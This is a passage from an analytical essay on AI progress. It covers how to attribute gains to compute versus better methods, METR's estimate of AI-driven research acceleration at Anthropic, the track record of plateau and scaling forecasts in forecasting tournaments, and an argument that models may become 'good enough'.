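*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses a made-up example to show how to measure the overlap between compute and better methods. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and the next year's model with three times as much. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have grown 3.3-fold. But at the old scale, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. On a log scale, 48% of the tenfold growth in effective compute comes from compute alone and 40% from methods alone. The remaining 12% exists only because the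 company both increased compute and improved its methods, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

Davidson expects this overlap to be small in companies' own figures, because they probably compare models every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The academic studies cover six or nine years, so the overlap in them could be much larger.

The bigger difficulty is that researchers need compute to find better methods. Most ideas for improving a language model fail, and nobody can tell which ones will work without training models to test them. That is why experiments use so much of OpenAI's compute. If a billion dollars' worth of experiments leads to a cheaper training recipe, the decomposition counts the entire improvement as coming from methods rather than spending.

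Companies also spent money on researchers and on tasks for reinforcement learning. That spending doesn't show up as training compute, so the progress it bought can be credited to better methods instead of to spending. Economists have a similar problem with productivity, which they often calculate as the growth that remains after accounting for labor and capital. That remainder includes the effects of every input nobody measured, along with any inventions it may reflect.

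Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this idea furthest with a model in which investment in compute also drives progress in methods. METR's time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, the 46% share greatly understates how much compute matters, because slower growth in compute would eventually slow the other 54% as well. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that investment in compute drives progress in methods. Their model also rules out the possibility that better AI could keep improving itself without more compute.

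### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the research, which connects money and methods more directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

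They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public evidence is less striking. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could instead fit a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with no other change in pace. The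 case for a continuing acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

If METR's estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the research by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Methods are only one source of growth in effective compute, so under the sixfold estimate, doubling total growth without adding compute any faster would require methods to improve 2.8 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for other causes. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments are equally important, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks the real figure may now be around ten, because each new improvement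 is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Those numbers assume that experiments did not get more compute than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks they probably did, because a company whose researchers produce many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI makes labor several times more productive and the company increases research compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI 44% of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

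This correction seems sensible, although Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If it is right, even the most striking example of progress through better methods may have depended heavily on spending. Running automated researchers also requires buying chips. In 2021, a company that wanted more research had to recruit scarce specialists, but by late 2026 it could get at least some of it by running more copies of a model. Data work may be especially suitable for this. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

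### What if spending had stayed at its 2021 level?

The shares alone can't show what would have happened without the investment boom, but they can give a range. If companies had spent the same amount on computing every year since 2021, while each dollar bought 49% more computing power annually, they could have afforded training runs about seven times as large after five years. Starting from the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, that growth would put the largest run at the end of 2026 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what was used to train GPT-4.

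How capable the models would be depends on how much the search for better methods would have slowed. The table compares each possibility with the actual growth rate of effective compute, assuming this rate was constant.

| What happens to methods when spending stays flat | Speed compared with actual progress | Progress made in five years | Similar to the best models of |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still improve 6-fold a year | 66% | 3.3 years' worth | Spring 2025 |
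| They still improve 3-fold a year, the low estimate | 58% | 2.9 years' worth | Late 2024 |
| Half of their 6-fold improvement depends on growth in compute | 47% | 2.3 years' worth | Spring 2024 |
| All of it depends on growth in compute | 27% | 1.3 years' worth | Spring 2023 |

In the first case, the best model at the end of 2026 would be something like o3. In the last, which follows the reasoning of Whitfill and colleagues, it would be something like GPT-4. None of these cases is a complete plateau, because even in the slowest, the best model would be far better than anything available in 2021, though it would have arrived about four years late.

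The Qwen comparison gives some support to the faster cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, only a third more than Gopher, and it outperformed a strong model from the previous year. So by 2025, a training run that a 2021 budget could easily have paid for could produce a very capable model. But Qwen's developers worked in an industry that had already built much larger models, learned from them and published many of the lessons. They could also use larger models to write training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would have learned how to train such a model on a 2021 budget.

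The third row is probably closer to the truth than the first or last, though the evidence for choosing a row is weak. Some of the most valuable ideas, such as training models to reason before they answer, did not obviously require a training run of Grok 4's size, but finding out that they worked required a good base model and many experiments. Flat budgets would also have meant fewer researchers and less purchased data, which the table leaves out. The acceleration METR reported in 2026 would almost certainly have come later, because it depended on models good enough to help with research.

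A frontier developer could narrow the range by training a model with its best 2026 methods but only as much compute as Gopher used, leaving out any text written by larger models. At Grok 4's estimated price per unit of compute, that run would cost little more than $1 million. Comparing the result with Gopher would show how much the new methods improve a model without added scale. Davidson asks companies to publish comparisons of this kind. Training a model with 2021 methods and 2026 compute would show what scale can do without new methods, but it would cost far more and the model would have little use beyond the experiment.

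Neither experiment would show whether researchers could have found those methods with less money. To find out, outsiders would need several years of figures on how much compute and labor went into research and how quickly efficiency improved in response. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute and how much of their research AI performs, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Regular reports from several companies might reveal a trend that one snapshot can't. They would be most informative if one company had to cut its research compute while its rivals kept growing, because outsiders could then see whether its methods improved more slowly.

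## How reliable have plateau arguments been compared with other forecasts?

Many plateau forecasts from the early 2020s included no number or date. Two forecasting competitions from the same period required both. Their results help show whether the skeptics were unusually bad at predicting AI or made the same mistake as nearly everyone else.

### Two competitions with numbers and dates

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organized the first competition in August 2021. About 70 forecasters on the platform Hypermind, the same panel that underestimated Chinchilla, predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

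| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. When they made their predictions, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was too fast. He paid about $2,500 for a second opinion from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

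The timing makes the MATH error look worse than it was. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the forecasts' deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Forecasters who took the surprise seriously did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

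The second competition was much larger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. For four months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

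| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Their low forecasts for AI reflected a judgment about AI rather than general pessimism about technology, and most of them had no public position to defend.

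The typical participant also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Even the median of all the forecasts did no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, a plateau forecast predicts a departure from the trend, and skilled people found it hard to outperform the trend with such predictions.

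By 2025, forecasters had mostly stopped underestimating benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test and too high on a programming test. Respondents who expected human-level machines later than 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected them sooner.

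### Nearly everyone underestimated the money

The tournament's forecasts of spending were further off than its forecasts of ability. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, and estimates of its training cost range from about $60 million to $100 million. Both groups expected the most expensive run to cost between $100 million and $180 million for 2030. Grok 4 probably cost several times that in 2025.

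The participants' written reasons resemble the plateau arguments of the time. They wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and one team cited an AI Impacts note for the claim that compute could keep growing for only a few more years. They also argued that Meta and Google were cutting costs, that training text was running short, and that better algorithms would make large training runs unnecessary. Some suspected that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon stop.

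Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader who looked up the full results wrote in a comment on a 2023 article in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. The article predicted that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. This is one of the few spending forecasts from the period that seems to have been about right.

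People who believed in rapid progress also underestimated growth in spending and revenue. In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year over the long run, but its latest estimate of recent growth in training costs is 250% a year. The enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

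### How did the optimists do?

The best-known early case that scaling would continue was *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen published after GPT-3's release in 2020. It argued that the scaling curves had not bent, that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, and that developers should expect to scale up 100 to 1,000 times further. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. The essay gave no date, but it correctly predicted the direction when many researchers considered the idea absurd.

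Gwern was wrong about why it would happen. In the essay, Gwern called it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In May 2022, in a list of two-year forecasts titled *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted that the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and its rivals followed. In later notes on the list, Gwern called this "the most important wrong prediction". Another forecast, that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by altered images, remains unconfirmed. Steinhardt's forecasters had been too hopeful about the same problem.

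Even Gwern seems to have overestimated how much compute progress would need. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Hage reports Gwern's calculation that human-level performance on GPT-3's tests would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every 16 months, the cost would fall to $1 billion in 2038. Models trained with a tiny fraction of that compute now match experts on many tests. Gwern assumed that the slope of the scaling curve would stay the same and that methods would improve only modestly, much as Thompson and colleagues did when they estimated the cost of a better image classifier.

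Other optimists promised too much too soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software is very good at some narrow kinds of image reading, but reading images is only part of the job, and hospitals still train radiologists and often struggle to hire enough. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

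Elon Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, rates this "mostly false" and adds that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another forecast in the collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following September. Although the forecast was wrong on its own terms, it was a better guide to what was coming than most expert opinion.

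Anthropic's forecast is still open. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposed a testable definition: such systems should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help and automate most remote white-collar work. The forecast fails if AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

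The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit part of Anthropic's description. But the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on every task Epoch tested, so they are a long way from automating most office work. Redwood Research sketched how the forecast could succeed, with AI making research engineers about five times as productive by September 2026. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labor by ten, which is higher, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The forecast will probably fail, but a 6% chance of success now looks too low.

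### Why the record is hard to score

Most of the famous forecasts are too loosely worded to score as hits or misses, so the two sides' success rates can't be compared. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It said they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to decisively refute that last claim, but a determined defender could still call it text that sounds like reasoning, because the post named no result that would count as real reasoning.

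Forecasts without a date are also hard to judge. In February 2025 Marcus told readers to expect a major correction in AI investment, "possibly soon". Share prices fell sharply that April, mainly because of new US tariffs, then recovered, and AI shares fell again in the autumn of 2026. Marcus could count either fall as the correction he predicted, while a critic could argue that neither qualified.

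Even carefully worded forecasts can be hard to judge. Cotra wrote down unusually specific forecasts for 2026, including one about whether AI could turn a one-paragraph request into a four-minute video with at least two characters and a somewhat coherent plot. When she checked the forecasts partway through the year in *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI products seemed to offer this, and Claude Fable at first judged that they had done it. But the best examples it could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

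Forecasters can also be careless when they give exact probabilities. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that, in a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, because the later deadline includes the earlier one.

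People also remember forecasts for being badly wrong. They have repeated Hinton's remark about radiologists and Marcus's title about a wall for years, but hardly anyone quotes the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who turned out to be reasonably accurate. A list of famous forecasts therefore makes both camps look worse than they were. It also mixes considered predictions with passing remarks. Steinhardt found that experts did much better in the tournament than hallway conversations had led him to expect, and thought that having to write down numbers had made them try harder.

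Both sides have also changed their claims. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes critics who name a limit, see a model pass it, and announce that some other limit is the real one. "Scaling" had mostly meant training larger models on more text, but soon after the disappointing pretraining results of 2024, its supporters expanded the term to include reinforcement learning and longer answers. The new definition was a reasonable description of what developers were doing, but it made the claim that scaling still worked much easier to defend.

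Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who joined Anthropic shortly after writing the essay, admits that one of his own forecasts was wrong. Around 2021 he was fairly sure that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a specific one in advance and to admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. Few of the people quoted on either side have done so.

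### Which assumptions went wrong?

The sample of forecasts is too small, and depends too much on what people remember, to support statistical conclusions. But we can still check whether three common assumptions appeared mainly in the forecasts that failed.

| Assumption | Forecasts it spoiled | Forecasts that survived it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods stay the same | Transformers peak at about 10^24 FLOP; errors ruin long answers | No image classifier reaches a 5% error rate on ImageNet by 2025 |
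| Willingness to pay stays the same | The largest training run of 2030 costs under $200 million | Nobody soon spends $13 billion on one training run |
| Today's failures are permanent | Models can't stay coherent beyond a few paragraphs | Models keep making up facts |

Each assumption appears on both sides of the table, so none is a reliable sign of error by itself. The assumptions seem to have failed where people had more to gain by proving them wrong. By 2025 few companies badly needed a slightly better ImageNet classifier, and no developer needed a $13 billion training run, because cheaper ones still produced large improvements. But a model that could write coherent pages or finish a long calculation was worth a great deal of money, and thousands of researchers were trying to build one. Made-up facts are a partial exception, because companies have worked hard to reduce them.

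MATH's creators found that scores on the benchmark rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just scale. They were largely right. To build Minerva, Google took a very large model, trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and chose the most common of many answers. But all this took about a year and a half, so a forecast that progress would be slow because it needed new methods would have been badly wrong.

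Optimists tended to make a different mistake. They assumed that once AI had an ability, it would do finished work almost at once. Hinton reasoned from AI's ability to read scans that it would replace radiologists. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and Redwood Research judged that this had not happened on time. Both had seen a real improvement but ignored most of what had to happen before it affected jobs.

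### Why false alarms don't rule out a plateau

The failures of past plateau forecasts are poor evidence that no plateau is coming. If progress were certain to stop one day, someone who warned every year that it was about to stop would be wrong every year except the last. Until then, their record would be the same as if progress were never going to stop.

Carlini gives the American space program as an example. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within another five and never recovered. Anyone who had warned each year from 1958 that the growth was about to end would have been wrong about seven times before being right. The growth ended because the government became less willing to pay, not because the engineering failed.

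Early data would not have revealed a ceiling even if one existed. In the standard S-shaped growth curve, the growth rate at any moment is

g = r(1 − y/K)

y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of r, and at 10% it is 90% of r. A quantity that initially doubled every year would take only a little over three years to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, where its growth rate is half of r. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect the initial 10% drop in the growth rate.

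How much six failed warnings should change anyone's mind depends on what that person believed about the plateau beforehand:

| Belief about when progress will stop | Chance that it stops in year 1 | Chance that it stops in year 7, after six false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance every year | 10% | 10% |
| Certain to stop within 20 years, each year equally likely | 5% | 7% |
| An unknown yearly chance, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely | 50% | 12.5% |

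The false alarms greatly lower the estimated risk of a plateau for someone who began with no idea how likely one was. They don't change the estimate of someone who assumed a fixed yearly risk, and they slightly raise it for someone who is sure a plateau will come within a limited time. The record discredits people who were confident every year that a plateau was near. It also weakens any new argument that relies on the same faulty step as an old one, but an argument with a different basis has to be answered separately.

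Carlini's position seems sensible. He expects something to eventually get in the way of exponential improvement, because scaling anything up by many orders of magnitude usually causes unforeseen problems, but he admits he has no idea what the obstacle will be.

### An argument that models are becoming good enough

One recent plateau argument avoids most of the mistakes of earlier ones. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) suggests that progress may stop because people no longer need better models enough to pay for them. In the 1960s Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner, because planes had been getting faster for decades. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving flight times was not worth the cost and the noise.

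Raffel thinks language models may be approaching the same point. Someone who wants a taco recipe does not need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. When Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small display bug, it built an elaborate testing system before changing two lines of code. Raffel suspects a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. Small models that run on ordinary computers are already useful for programming, and better methods keep reducing the compute they need. He would prefer that developers shrink good models instead of building larger ones.

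This argument doesn't assume that methods will stop improving or that today's failures are permanent. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 in favor of a cheaper model shows the effect is real. However, Raffel overstates how fast costs are rising, because the fivefold yearly growth he cites is Epoch AI's figure for compute, not cost.

The comparison with airplanes is also weak, because a better model can do work that a weaker one can't do at all, while a supersonic plane provides the same service in less time. Raffel asks what greater ability offers "other than the ability to be lazy", but employers pay a great deal to save their staff effort. The argument depends on demand for intelligence staying fixed, much as earlier forecasts depended on budgets staying fixed, and so far revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected.

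Raffel gives no date, so testing the argument requires adding one. It would be strong evidence for Raffel if, by the end of 2028, most customer spending went to models at least a year behind the best available, and the largest training runs had stopped growing even though developers could still raise money and buy chips. If most of the money still goes to the newest models at higher prices, the argument will have failed for now. If investors withdraw while customers are still waiting for access to the best models, progress might also slow, but the cause would be a loss of funding, which is much closer to what happened to NASA than to the supersonic airliner.
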